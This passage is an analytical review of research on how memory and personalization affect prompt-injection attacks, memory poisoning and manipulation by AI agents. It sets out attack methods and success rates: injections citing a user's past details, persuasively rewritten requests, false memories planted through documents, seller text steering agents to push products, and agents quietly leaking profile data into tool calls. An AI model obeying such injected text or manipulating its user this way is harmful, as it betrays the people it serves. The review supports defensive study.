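# Does personalization make AI agents easier to attack, and their users easier to manipulate?

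## How assistants personalize, and what an attacker could do with it

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines personalization as a process in which an AI system adapts its behavior using information that it has, or can infer, about an individual. Online shops and advertisers have personalized for years. Assistants built on language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, began to do so widely from 2024, as companies gave them memory, which is information that the software saves from one conversation and shows to the model in later ones.

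Over the same period, many assistants became agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment service. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot also gives adversaries more to exploit. Giving an agent memory is one of those decisions. It raises the questions of whether stored personal information helps an outsider take control of the agent, and whether it helps an agent that serves someone else's ends to manipulate its own user.

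### What an assistant stores

The simplest kind of memory is a saved fact. In February 2024, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) found that ChatGPT's memory feature worked through a tool named "bio". The model used the tool to save short notes, which then appeared in the context of later conversations. The context is all the text the model processes when it writes an answer. Users could read the notes and delete individual ones.

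In April 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT draw on users' past chats, whether or not they had asked it to remember them. *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes the feature as a detailed summary of earlier conversations that ChatGPT inserts at the start of each new one. Willison's summary included a home town, a fondness for pelicans, an interest in databases and the number of days Willison had used ChatGPT in the past month. When Willison asked ChatGPT to dress a dog in a pelican costume, the memory also led it to include a sign for Half Moon Bay in the picture. Willison lives there but had not mentioned the town in the request.

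OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that reads many past conversations, writes a profile from them and revises it over time. If the profile notes that the user will go to Singapore in July, the process updates it after the trip to note that the user went. *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, an article on the news site The Decoder, describes the profile as prose with sections such as work, hobbies and travel.

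Other sources feed the same store. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, a profile that users fill in by hand. Users can view a summary of all this, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves individual topics while the user is chatting, can search old conversations through a tool, and by default leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that chat now shares one memory with Cowork, the company's agent for carrying out tasks. The agent can therefore use what a user mentioned in chat when it acts.

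Unlike the other sources, connected mail and calendars let people other than the user add content. This matters for security because anyone with the user's address can send a message or an invitation.

### How a stored fact returns to the model

The model itself does not change when an assistant "remembers" something. The software stores text and later pastes it back in. *Bi-Mem* (2026), a paper on memory design, writes the process as three functions:

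1. Building: *M* = *f*<sub>cons</sub>(*C*). The software turns the record of past exchanges, *C*, into a bank of short memory units, *M*.
2. Retrieval: for a new request *q*, a search function picks the *K* units in *M* that are most relevant to *q*.
3. Answering: *r* = *f*<sub>LLM</sub>(*q*, *m*<sub>1</sub>, …, *m*<sub>K</sub>). The model writes its response *r* from the request and the retrieved units together.

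For example, a user might tell an assistant in March about a trip to Singapore planned for July and, in a separate chat, mention being worried about money. The building step saves these as two lines in the memory bank. In May, the user asks for help finding somewhere to stay, without naming the city or a budget. The search step compares that request with the stored lines and selects both, and the software places them before the question. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a study of how models use memories, lists memories as numbered entries above the user's question. The model receives the city, the worry and the request as one piece of text, and will probably answer with a list of cheap hotels in Singapore.

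Some systems put the user's whole profile into the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before every conversation, instead of searching the profile for relevant parts. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) compared this method with retrieving only the three most relevant sentences and found similar results. The placement may still matter for security, because developers train models to give the system prompt more authority than any other input, and a false line in the profile would appear among the operator's instructions.

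Stored details can also leave the assistant through web searches. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use them to word a search, for instance by adding a dietary preference when looking for restaurants.

### What 80 people's ChatGPT memories contained

Companies rarely publish what their assistants store about real people. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained this data through the GDPR, the European data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds on them. Eighty regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, requested and donated their histories. The researchers looked for traces of the "bio" tool and found 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

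To see whether users had asked ChatGPT to store each item, they searched the preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" or "forget". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% unprompted, though the true share is probably a little lower because a keyword search misses requests in unusual wording.

Of the entries, 28% held personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% held data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health data. OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive information unless the user asked. More than half of the entries (52%) recorded something about the person's state of mind, and 73% of those recorded a wish, preference or goal. The language model GPT-4o classified the entries. Its agreement with human annotators was 93% on states of mind but 74% on the legal categories, so the figures for personal data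 are less reliable.

Most entries were faithful to what users had written. GPT-4o, again as judge, rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One person had asked for bands like Nirvana, and the memory recorded that the user likes Nirvana. Some entries that looked unsupported may have come from uploaded files, which the judge could not see.

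The study has a small sample and covers saved notes, which OpenAI has since largely replaced with the background profile, which depends even less on users asking to have something saved. The study found that memories tend to record what people want and plan, which is useful to anyone writing a persuasive message. It also found that saving is mostly automatic, so hostile text that enters a conversation can end up in memory without the user's approval.

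### Indirect prompt injection

An outsider's main way to take control of an agent is indirect prompt injection. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this attack as placing instructions in outside content so that an agent takes actions its user has not authorized. The attacker never talks to the agent. For example, a user asks for a summary of a hotel's web page, the page contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's mail, and the agent forwards it.

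Ordinary software can keep commands and data in separate channels, but a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request, the memories and the web page as a single stream of text. Developers label the parts with role tags and train the model to follow text with the user's tag and to treat text with a tool's tag only as information.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models treat text according to its label. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, which tag surrounded the passage. Then they took 200 real conversations and relabeled the users' words as tool output. In all four models, the classifier still gave the text a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's, so its style outweighed its label. The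 confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the injections that registered least as user text succeeded 2% of the time, and those that registered most succeeded 70% of the time. The four models were of moderate size (20 to 120 billion parameters), and the researchers left larger ones to later work.

This result suggests one reason why personal details might help an attacker. An injection that mentions Singapore and a tight budget could sound more like the user, or at least like part of the user's task, though Ye and colleagues did not test this. Even so, as Han and colleagues point out, a fact from a genuine earlier conversation does not authorize the payment or message that an attacker attaches to it.

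### Four routes from personal information to harm

The user with the Singapore trip and the money worries could be harmed in four ways, which require the attacker to have quite different capabilities.

In a tailored injection, an outsider reads the user's personal information and writes an injection to fit it. For example, the maker of a malicious plug-in who has seen the user's chats could hide an instruction in a travel page, presenting an unauthorized payment as a step towards the cheap fare the user wanted. Han and colleagues study this kind of attacker, who can read earlier conversations but not change them, and can plant one message later.

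In memory poisoning, an attacker gets false information saved in an agent's memory. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the user. For example, a web page the agent reads in March causes it to save a false note that the user trusts a certain booking company, and in May the agent books with that company. Chu describes the same pattern, in which a document from a routine web search alters an agent's memory and affects an unrelated session weeks later.

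Even without an outside attacker, true and harmless details about a user can change what a model agrees to do. A model that refuses to help pad a travel insurance claim might agree if its notes on the user mention money trouble, because they make the request look understandable. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) compared answers to harmful requests with and without personal memories. Harmful requests that fitted the user's persona were about as likely to succeed as ordinary harmful requests when the memory was empty, and much more likely once the researchers had filled it.

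The last route is a compromised agent, one that serves an outsider's or operator's goal while appearing to serve its user. For example, an agent that earns a commission on an expensive package might use the user's worries, which are in its context, to present the package as a saving. Because the target is a person, researchers have to measure what people choose or believe.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What counts as success | Comparison without personal data |
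|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored injection | To read personal information and place one text | The agent carries out the attacker's task | An equally well-written injection with the details removed |
| Memory poisoning | To get a text saved | The agent acts on it in a later conversation | The same text, with memory switched off |
| Harmless details | Nothing beyond the user's ordinary memories | The model carries out a request it should refuse | The same request with an empty memory |
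| Compromised agent | To set the agent's goal and use its profile of the user | The user's choice or belief moves | The same goal with no profile |

### Why a high success rate is not enough

The table's last column describes a generic control, which is the same attack or argument without personal information. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Readers can't tell whether personalization affected that rate unless they can compare it with the rate for a generic control.

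Suppose that tailored attacks succeed 45% of the time. If researchers delete the personal details, Singapore and the budget, from the injections and 40% still succeed, the personal data contributed 5 percentage points. If only 10% still succeed, it contributed 35 points. The 45% success rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Comparing the tailored attacks only with a crude stock injection that works 25% of the time would also be misleading, because tailoring would appear to add 20 points even though, in the first case, 15 of them came from better writing.

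Han and colleagues tested four versions of their attack. The full version, which included a detail from the user's earlier conversation and rewrote the request to make it persuasive, succeeded 44.6% of the time. The rewrite alone succeeded 38.0% of the time, the detail alone 29.5%, and the default injection 24.6%. The full attack thus beat the default by 20 percentage points, but the personal detail added only 4.9 points to the default and 6.6 to the rewritten version. They give no margins of error.

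*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found a larger gap between injections with and without light tailoring of the wording. With tailoring, successes rose from 7 to 39 on one test website and from 14 to 35 on another. The samples were small, and the paper cautions against generalizing from them.

How much a tailored injection seems to add depends on the strength of the generic attack it is compared with. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. When the attacker could revise the text in response to the agent, over up to 64 attempts, success rose to 30.66% against the most resistant model and 95.41% against the least resistant. That attacker adapted to the agent, not to a user. A tailored injection would seem much more effective than the fixed ones but might add nothing to the revised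 ones, and against the least resistant model it could add fewer than 5 percentage points. A fair test therefore needs a strong generic attack for comparison and the same number of attempts for both, since a personal detail may help an attacker with one attempt more than an attacker with 64.

Comparing correct and wrong personal details can help show whether an attack benefits from their accuracy or only from sounding personal. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), an injection that referred only to "the user" succeeded in 12.69% of cases. Using the user's correct name raised the rate by about 4 points, while using a wrong name lowered it to 11.1%. The accuracy of the name seems to have helped the attack, though not much.

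The control is at least as important in studies of people, because people change during an experiment even without personalization. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 participants discuss relationship problems with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, another's received a profile from a questionnaire, and a third group's started fresh each day. Personalization affected how people shared information and took advice. But their sense of the chatbot's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, and without the third group the researchers could easily have attributed those changes to personalization.

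## Prompt injections written to fit the user's task or past conversations

An attacker can write a prompt injection to match the task an agent is working on or the agent's past conversations with its user. Matching the task rarely requires personal information, because many people give agents similar tasks. For example, an attacker can guess that an agent opening a calendar event is looking for its details. Matching past conversations requires access to them, and they are private. Researchers have tested both approaches, but only the experiments on past conversations test how much personal information helps the attacker.

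### Why injections on the user's own topic are harder to block

*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections by nine properties, including whether the injected instruction concerns the subject of the user's task. In one example, a user asks an agent to summarize an invoice. An off-topic injection makes the agent advertise an unrelated product, while an on-topic injection makes it report a lower total than the invoice shows.

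On-topic injections are harder to block. Some defenses limit the agent to actions that the user's request calls for. This can stop an injection from making the agent send an unrelated payment, but not from making it report a false total when the user asked for a total. Other defenses use a classifier, a model that scans incoming text for hostile instructions. The classifier has to distinguish an on-topic instruction from legitimate content about the same subject, and the two can be very similar.

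Chang and colleagues also describe a demonstrated attack on a real agent connected to the code-sharing site GitHub. The attacker posted an ordinary-looking bug report in a public project. When the user asked the agent to deal with the report, the agent copied information from the user's private projects into a public one. The attacker didn't need to know anything about the user, only that someone would probably ask an agent to handle the report.

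Injections of this kind often succeeded in earlier experiments. In *Mind the Web* (2025), Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues disguised injections as helpful guidance for a web agent's task and succeeded 80 to 100% of the time. *TopicAttack* (2025) used an invented conversation to lead gradually from the original subject to the injected instruction. It succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests, even with defenses in place. To measure how much of this success comes from fitting the injection to the task or conversation, researchers need to compare pairs of injections that differ in little else.

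*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) contains a few pairs of injections that request the same action. The agent rejected the version that declared the user's task finished and demanded something new. It accepted the version that presented the action as a small step within the task, and then finished the user's task. The pairs are illustrations, and the paper does not estimate how often this difference in framing determines whether an agent accepts an injection.

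### Changing a few words to match the task

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, measured the effect of fitting injections to the user's task. They used working copies of six popular websites and gave agents 18 everyday tasks, such as reading email or looking up an event. For each task they wrote 35 injections, which combined seven principles of human persuasion with five known methods of manipulating language models. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Across six models, this happened in 25% of runs, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

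The tailoring experiment used the two tasks they describe as the most vulnerable, one on a copy of Google Calendar and one on a copy of the food delivery service DoorDash. They changed at most 20% of each injection's text, replacing general wording with words for whatever the user had asked about. For example, they replaced a reference to "content" with one to the details of the event. They tested each model with 35 untailored and 35 tailored injections on each site, so one success changes a success rate by 2.9 percentage points. The table shows the number of successful injections, starting with the models for which tailoring increased that number most on the calendar site.

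| Model (35 trials per cell) | Calendar, untailored | Calendar, tailored | Food delivery, untailored | Food delivery, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 15 | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All six models (210 trials) | 7 (3.3%) | 39 (18.6%) | 14 (6.7%) | 35 (16.7%) |

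On average, tailoring raised the attack success rate by 15.3 percentage points on the calendar site and 10.0 on the food delivery site. The effect varied widely between models, and a model's result on one site did not reliably predict its result on the other. DeepSeek-R1 went from 3 successful attacks to 15 on the calendar but from 8 to 7 on food delivery. GPT-5 went from one to two on the calendar and stayed at zero on food delivery. Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 11 of the 21 additional successes on food delivery.

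The results also come from only one task per site. The 35 trials in each cell are different wordings of an attack on that task, so they give little idea of how tailoring would work on others. The untailored rates are oddly low, given that these were the two most vulnerable tasks in a benchmark whose average was 25%. Low starting rates make the multiples (5.6 and 2.5 times) look large, so the gains in percentage points are safer to compare.

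Other features of the attack mattered more than tailoring. In a separate comparison on one email task, Korgul and colleagues gave three models the same injections with either a button or a link. Injections with a button succeeded 46 to 66% of the time, and those with a link succeeded 6 to 9% of the time.

The injections in this experiment contained nothing personal, although the paper calls them "personalised". The same wording would have suited anyone who gave the agent that task. The experiment shows that a few words of context can make an injection more effective, at least against some models from 2025. It does not show whether facts about the user would have the same effect, and the paper acknowledges that it did not try richer, user-specific tailoring.

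### Citing a detail from an earlier conversation

Han and colleagues did use the history. Their software, ContextLure, carries out an attack in four steps:

1. The attacker has a fixed goal, such as an unauthorized bank transfer, and a copy of a harmless conversation between the user and the agent.
2. The software lists details from the conversation, each with a pointer to the message it came from, and selects one.
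3. The software writes a single message that combines the goal with the detail, and the attacker places it in a web page, an email or a tool's output.
4. The agent reads the message. The attacker gets no feedback and no second attempt.

The software sorts details into six kinds. For the user planning a trip to Singapore, these details might be an event (the departure in July), an operational fact (a card with a low limit), a preference (the cheapest fare), a relationship (a sister who is coming along), the status of a task (a failed hotel booking), and a goal (finding somewhere to stay). Each detail is true, and the agent can find it in the conversation.

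The detail gives the agent no reason to do what the attacker wants, so the software also rewrites the request. One style presents the action as important, another presents it as urgent, and a third claims that doing nothing will have bad consequences or leave a responsibility unmet. The researchers compared these styles with a plain version of the request.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote five-message conversations based on existing collections of customer-service and booking dialogues, and no real users took part. The model was not given the attacker's goal, so it could not tailor the conversations to the attack. However, the researchers chose dialogues that ended with a task unresolved. This probably favors the attacker, because an extra step can be presented as part of finishing the task.

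They then ran the attacks on two standard test sets. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and InjecAgent covers attacks that steal data or cause direct harm.

### How much the detail adds

The four success rates that Han and colleagues reported for versions of their attack come from AgentDojo. Set out in a grid, they show the gain from the rewriting as well as the gain from the detail:

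| | No personal detail | Personal detail | Gain from the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 24.6% | 29.5% | 4.9 points |
| Persuasive rewriting | 38.0% | 44.6% | 6.6 points |
| Gain from rewriting | 13.4 points | 15.1 points | |

Of the 20-point gain, a little over a quarter came from including a detail about the user. The rest came from rewriting the injection more persuasively, which an attacker can do without having read anything about the user. Experiments on political persuasion, covered in a later section, find a similar split when the target is a person.

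Rewriting alone reached 85% of the full attack's success rate, which fits poorly with Han and colleagues' conclusion that the attack needs both components. There is also little sign that the two strengthen each other, since their combined gain was 1.7 points more than the sum of their separate gains.

Even the gain of 5 to 7 points is uncertain, because the paper does not report the number of cases behind these four rates. In a different comparison on AgentDojo, with 74 matched cases, urgent requests that cited a detail succeeded 14.9 points more often than plain requests that cited none (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 28.4). In a sample of that size, an effect of 5 to 7 points would be indistinguishable from chance. The experiment also cannot show whether the detail has to be true or only has to sound familiar, because none of the four versions cited a false detail.

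Persuasive rewriting reduced how often the agent finished the user's own task, from 24.7% to 14.0% of cases. When the rewrite included the personal detail, the agent finished it in 18.5%. An attack is harder to notice when the agent still finishes the user's task, so a personal detail could help an attacker in a way that the success rate doesn't measure.

ContextLure did only slightly better than ChatInject, the best attack in the paper's main results that uses no personal information. ChatInject disguises injected text with the formatting that separates speakers in a conversation. On AgentDojo, with the model Qwen3.5-27B, ContextLure succeeded 33.8% of the time and ChatInject 32.3%. On InjecAgent, the rates were 87.3% and 85.8%. ContextLure's lead on AgentDojo was 2.0 points with MiniMax-M2.7 and 3.7 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An attacker without access to the user's history could thus have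 done almost as well by using ChatInject. Adding personal details to ChatInject might make it more effective, but the study did not test that combination.

The paper's abstract gives ContextLure's success rate on AgentDojo as 67.4%, but the main results table gives an overall success rate of 33.8%. In that table, 67.4% is the share of users' own tasks that the agent completed while under attack, so the abstract's figure seems to have been copied from the wrong column. The abstract's 87.3% for InjecAgent does match the table.

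### Details about the user and details about the task

Han and colleagues also varied whether the software picked a detail about the user, a detail about the task or one at random. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and urgent wording, injections with a detail about the task succeeded 84.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those with a detail about the user and 42.4% for those with a random one. When the wording warned of consequences, injections with a detail about the user succeeded most often, at 50.4%, compared with 42.4% for each of the other two.

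With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the type of detail hardly mattered. Averaged over the three persuasive styles, injections using task details succeeded 45.3% of the time, compared with 44.2% for user details and 43.5% for random details. The advantage of task details therefore comes largely from one combination in one model. User details show no consistent advantage in either model.

This is roughly what we would expect if a detail works by making the attacker's action look like part of the user's task. A failed booking gives the agent a reason to take another step, unlike the fact that the user likes window seats. Korgul and colleagues' results fit the same explanation, but neither study tested it directly.

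### Results from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The conversations in Han and colleagues' study were short, synthetic and text-only, and did not include the long-term memory that consumer assistants have. Most of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate ranged from 11.2% with GLM-5.1 to 41.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

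A public competition tested models from the large American companies with attackers who knew even more. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Participants could read the whole conversation that preceded the attack and knew which action they had to trigger. In most scenarios they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing what had happened. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

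Every participant in the competition saw the conversation, so the results do not measure how much that knowledge helped. They do show that full knowledge of a conversation is far from enough against the more resistant models. Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because a real attacker would have to find out about the conversation separately. But the rates include all of the participants' failed attempts on the way to a working injection, so an attacker who sent only tested injections could do better.

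### Defenses against tailored injections

Han and colleagues repeated their comparison on AgentDojo with five defenses. Two detectors, a prompt-injection classifier and the commercial product Lakera Guard, scan outside text for injections. The other three defenses change what the model reads by telling it to ignore instructions in outside content, marking where outside content begins and ends, or repeating the user's request.

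| Defense | Plain request | Detail only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 29.5% | 38.0% | 44.6% |
| Prompt-injection classifier | 1.9% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| Lakera Guard | 3.1% | 8.0% | 18.9% | 16.5% |
| Instruction to ignore outside commands | 5.8% | 13.9% | 12.8% | 19.4% |
| Marking outside content | 5.2% | 11.6% | 22.1% | 27.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 2.3% | 13.3% | 23.6% | 21.6% |

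The classifier was the most effective defense. It cut the full attack's success rate from 44.6% to 6.2% and raised the share of users' tasks the agent completed from 18.5% to 28.2%. The experiment measured task completion only during attacks, so it does not show how often the classifier would block harmless text in normal use. The attacker also had only one attempt and did not adapt to the defense. Attackers who can revise their text usually do better.

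Several of the other defenses look much stronger against a plain injection than against a well-written one. When the defense was to repeat the user's request, the plain injection succeeded 2.3% of the time and the full attack 21.6%. A company that tested this defense only with plain injections would greatly overestimate its protection.

Most of that gap again comes from the rewriting. Averaged over the five defenses, the personal detail added 6.1 points to a plain injection but only 1.9 to a rewritten one. Under Lakera Guard and repetition, the rewritten attack did slightly worse with the detail than without it. These averages are uncertain because the paper doesn't give the number of cases behind the underlying figures.

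None of these defenses addresses the basic trick of using a true fact to justify an action that nobody approved. Checking whether the user's transfer failed, for example, would not help, because it did fail. Han and colleagues recommend checking each action instead, though they did not test this proposal. Before a payment or message goes out, separate software would compare it with the user's request and a record of what the user has permitted, and would ask the user if these did not cover it.

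### How an attacker could get the user's information

ContextLure assumes that the attacker can already read the conversation. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could get this access through a malicious plug-in or a compromised retrieval system (the software that looks up past conversations), but they did not examine how difficult either would be.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested another possible leak. To use a tool, an agent fills in fields, and their contents go to whoever runs the tool. An agent with the user's profile in its context might copy parts of it into those fields.

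In the experiment, agents had to prepare a product offer for an invented customer. Their context included the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, as well as a memo supposedly controlled by an attacker. In most versions, the memo described these details as necessary for a compliance review. The tool had fields that could hold the details. The researchers varied how insistent the memo was and how strictly the agent's instructions protected the details. They ran 120 sessions with two DeepSeek and three Claude models.

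Agents copied at least one of the four details into the tool call in 60 of the 120 sessions, and copied 3.25 on average when they did. These totals include 30 sessions whose instructions contained no privacy rule. In the 90 sessions with a rule, agents disclosed details in 40 (44%). The strictest rule named the four details, prohibited their use for this purpose and took precedence over any memo. Under that rule, the DeepSeek models disclosed nothing in 12 sessions, while the Claude models disclosed something in 8 of 18.

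A user might not notice these leaks. The two DeepSeek models leaked details in 26 sessions without ever writing that they were making an exception to the policy. If an application displayed only the agent's answer, and not the contents of the tool call, the user would see no sign of the leak.

Dong and colleagues also looked for a less obvious leak, in which an agent does not disclose the income but lets it influence another field. They tested three different incomes and prohibited the agents from using them. The agents chose the same product tier in all 60 calls.

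As a remedy, they built a monitor that inspects each tool call before it goes out. In a small test, it blocked all 21 prohibited calls and allowed all three permitted ones. It recognizes only exact copies and conversions that the developer has registered in advance, so a paraphrase could get past it.

The experiment used one artificial task, and the researchers intercepted the calls before any data left the computer. The leaked details were demographic and did not include the kinds of plans and failed bookings that ContextLure cites. The study did not use the leaked details to write an injection, so it is evidence for only the first stage of a two-stage attack.

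An attacker could also obtain personal details with an earlier injection. In the banking tests of *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, most agents resisted requests for passwords but remained vulnerable to injections that asked for other personal data they had seen during the task. But if a generic injection has already worked on an agent, the attacker may not need a tailored one.

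### Injections that draw on stored preferences

No published experiment appears to have tested injections that an attacker wrote to fit the preferences in an assistant's memory. In 16 of Han and colleagues' cases, the cited detail was a preference stated in a conversation. A plain request that cited the preference succeeded in 2 cases, and a version that made the action sound important succeeded in 9. Both versions contained the preference, so the difference came from the rewriting, not the personal information.

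An attacker might not need to know the user's preferences, because the agent can tailor the attack using the information it has about the user. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a seller who controls only the text attached to its own product. The text instructs the agent to favor the product, connect it with whatever information the agent has about the user, and offer help with the next steps. The text is the same for every user, and the seller never sees any private information.

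GPT-5 was the assistant, and six language models played the users. The researchers ran 144 cases for each combination of user model, simulated environment and condition, and counted how often the user agreed to the seller's product. In the three environments, the average rates were 9.5%, 15.9% and 27.0% with neutral product text, and 86.9%, 62.8% and 60.6% with the full injection.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the personal connection by comparing an injection that only promoted the product with one that also told the agent to relate it to the user. GPT-5 also played the user in these tests. The added instruction raised agreement by 36.1 points in the first environment, 16.7 in the second and 4.9 in the third.

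The differences have a lot to do with how each environment handles personal information. In the first, the information is in a notes app. The agent never connected it with the product when the injection only promoted the product, but did so in 93% of cases when the injection told it to. In the third, a memory system supplies the information automatically, and the agent was already using it every time it recommended the product. The 4.9-point gain there therefore measures the effect of the additional instruction, not of the information. Consumer assistants that paste memories into every conversation most resemble the third environment, where the experiment has no comparison without personal data.

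A follow-up test in the first environment came closer to isolating the effect of the information. The researchers showed 43 pairs of the agent's proposals to simulated users again. Users accepted 55.8% of the proposals that only promoted the product and 90.7% of those that matched it to their requirements. Making the promotional version more than twice as long raised acceptance only to 60.5%. Users accepted none of the proposals when the configuration described did not suit them.

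Accurate personal information made a large difference, but part of that difference is ordinary good service. People have reason to prefer a product in the configuration they need, and Wang and colleagues used only products that were compatible with the user's core requirements. The clearer sign of harm is that users sometimes accepted the seller's product even when it was both weaker and more expensive than its rivals, though less often than when it was competitive. The users were language models, so the rates are weak evidence of how often real people would agree.

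## False memories planted in personal assistants

An ordinary prompt injection has to work while the agent is reading it, but memory poisoning can take effect in a later conversation, as with the false note about a booking company in the first section.

*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) describes a similar case. A user gives an agent a document and asks a question about it. The document also contains an unrelated rule, which the agent saves. When the user later asks for a new calendar event, the agent retrieves the rule and adds the attacker's account to the guest list, which discloses the event. The attacker only has to publish the document and wait for someone to use it.

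### Four stages, each of which can fail

A false memory has to pass through four stages before it does harm:

1. Reading: The agent has to open the hostile page, email or file. The attacker cannot choose when this happens, or whether it does. Most experiments hand the content to the agent, so their success rates take this stage for granted.
2. Storing: The agent has to save the text. The model may refuse, or it may summarize the page and leave the hostile part out.
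3. Retrieval: In a later conversation, the software has to pick the false memory out of everything else in the store.
4. Action: The model has to follow the memory instead of ignoring it.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a single hostile instruction through five memory systems. They placed it in a tool's output during an agent's first task, then had the agent do up to 34 more tasks. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, four of the systems stored at least part of the instruction in 98 to 99% of runs. Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from each conversation, did so in 61%.

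Graphiti stored the instruction in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only 33% of later tasks. In one banking test, it kept the full text, but its search returned short facts that left the instruction out. When a system retrieved the instruction, the agent carried it out 14% of the time with Mem0 and 23 to 24% with the other four.

Hostile text can enter an agent's memory without looking like a command. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways an agent comes to store content. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something, follow a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant, condense a long conversation when it runs out of space, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three cases, the model decides for itself what to keep, so it can save a false statement that reads like useful information.

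### Why success rates from different stages do not compare

Once the agent has read the hostile text, the chance of harm is a product of three factors:

*P*(harm) = *P*(stored) × *P*(retrieved, if stored) × *P*(acted on, if retrieved)

A study that reports only one of the three factors can give a high number for an attack that rarely works. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three. They built 700 test cases, each pairing a document, such as a news article or legal filing, with a false memory about the user. Five hundred of the memories concerned what the assistant would say or believe, such as an invented brand preference. The other 200 concerned what an agent would do, such as where it would upload files.

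To test for delayed effects, they put false memories among harmless ones, started a new conversation without the document and gave the assistant a task. Half the tasks were about the same subject as the false memory. The table shows the results for those tasks and for memories about actions.

| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
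| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The paper's abstract gives the range in the last column, 60 to 89%, as the rate at which poisoned memories caused the attacker's intended actions, but this range covers only memories that the assistant had already stored and retrieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of those memories, but it stored so few poisoned memories that the whole attack would succeed about 4% of the time.

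Pulipaka and colleagues report combined rates for the stages of 3.0% to 66.0% across the six models. Multiplying the three rates for GPT-5.4 gives 79%, which is higher than any of these, so multiplying separately measured rates gives only an approximate combined rate.

The false memories mostly had no effect until their subject came up. When the later task was on an unrelated subject, the combined rate was at most 5% for memories about actions and 1% for memories about what the assistant would say.

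Other studies measure "attack success" at different stages. Dash, Ge and colleagues count an attack as successful once the agent has saved the attacker's text, and report an average rate of 50.5% on two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software retrieved the false memory in up to 35.4% of cases, and that the attack succeeded in up to 76.6% of the cases in which the memory was retrieved. If both maximums came from the same test, the attack would work about 27% of the time overall.

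Rates also depend on whether researchers count tasks or runs. Yang and colleagues found that an agent using the memory system A-MEM followed the planted instruction in 21% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 46% of runs. The figure for runs is more relevant if the attacker needs only one payment.

### False memories delivered by email

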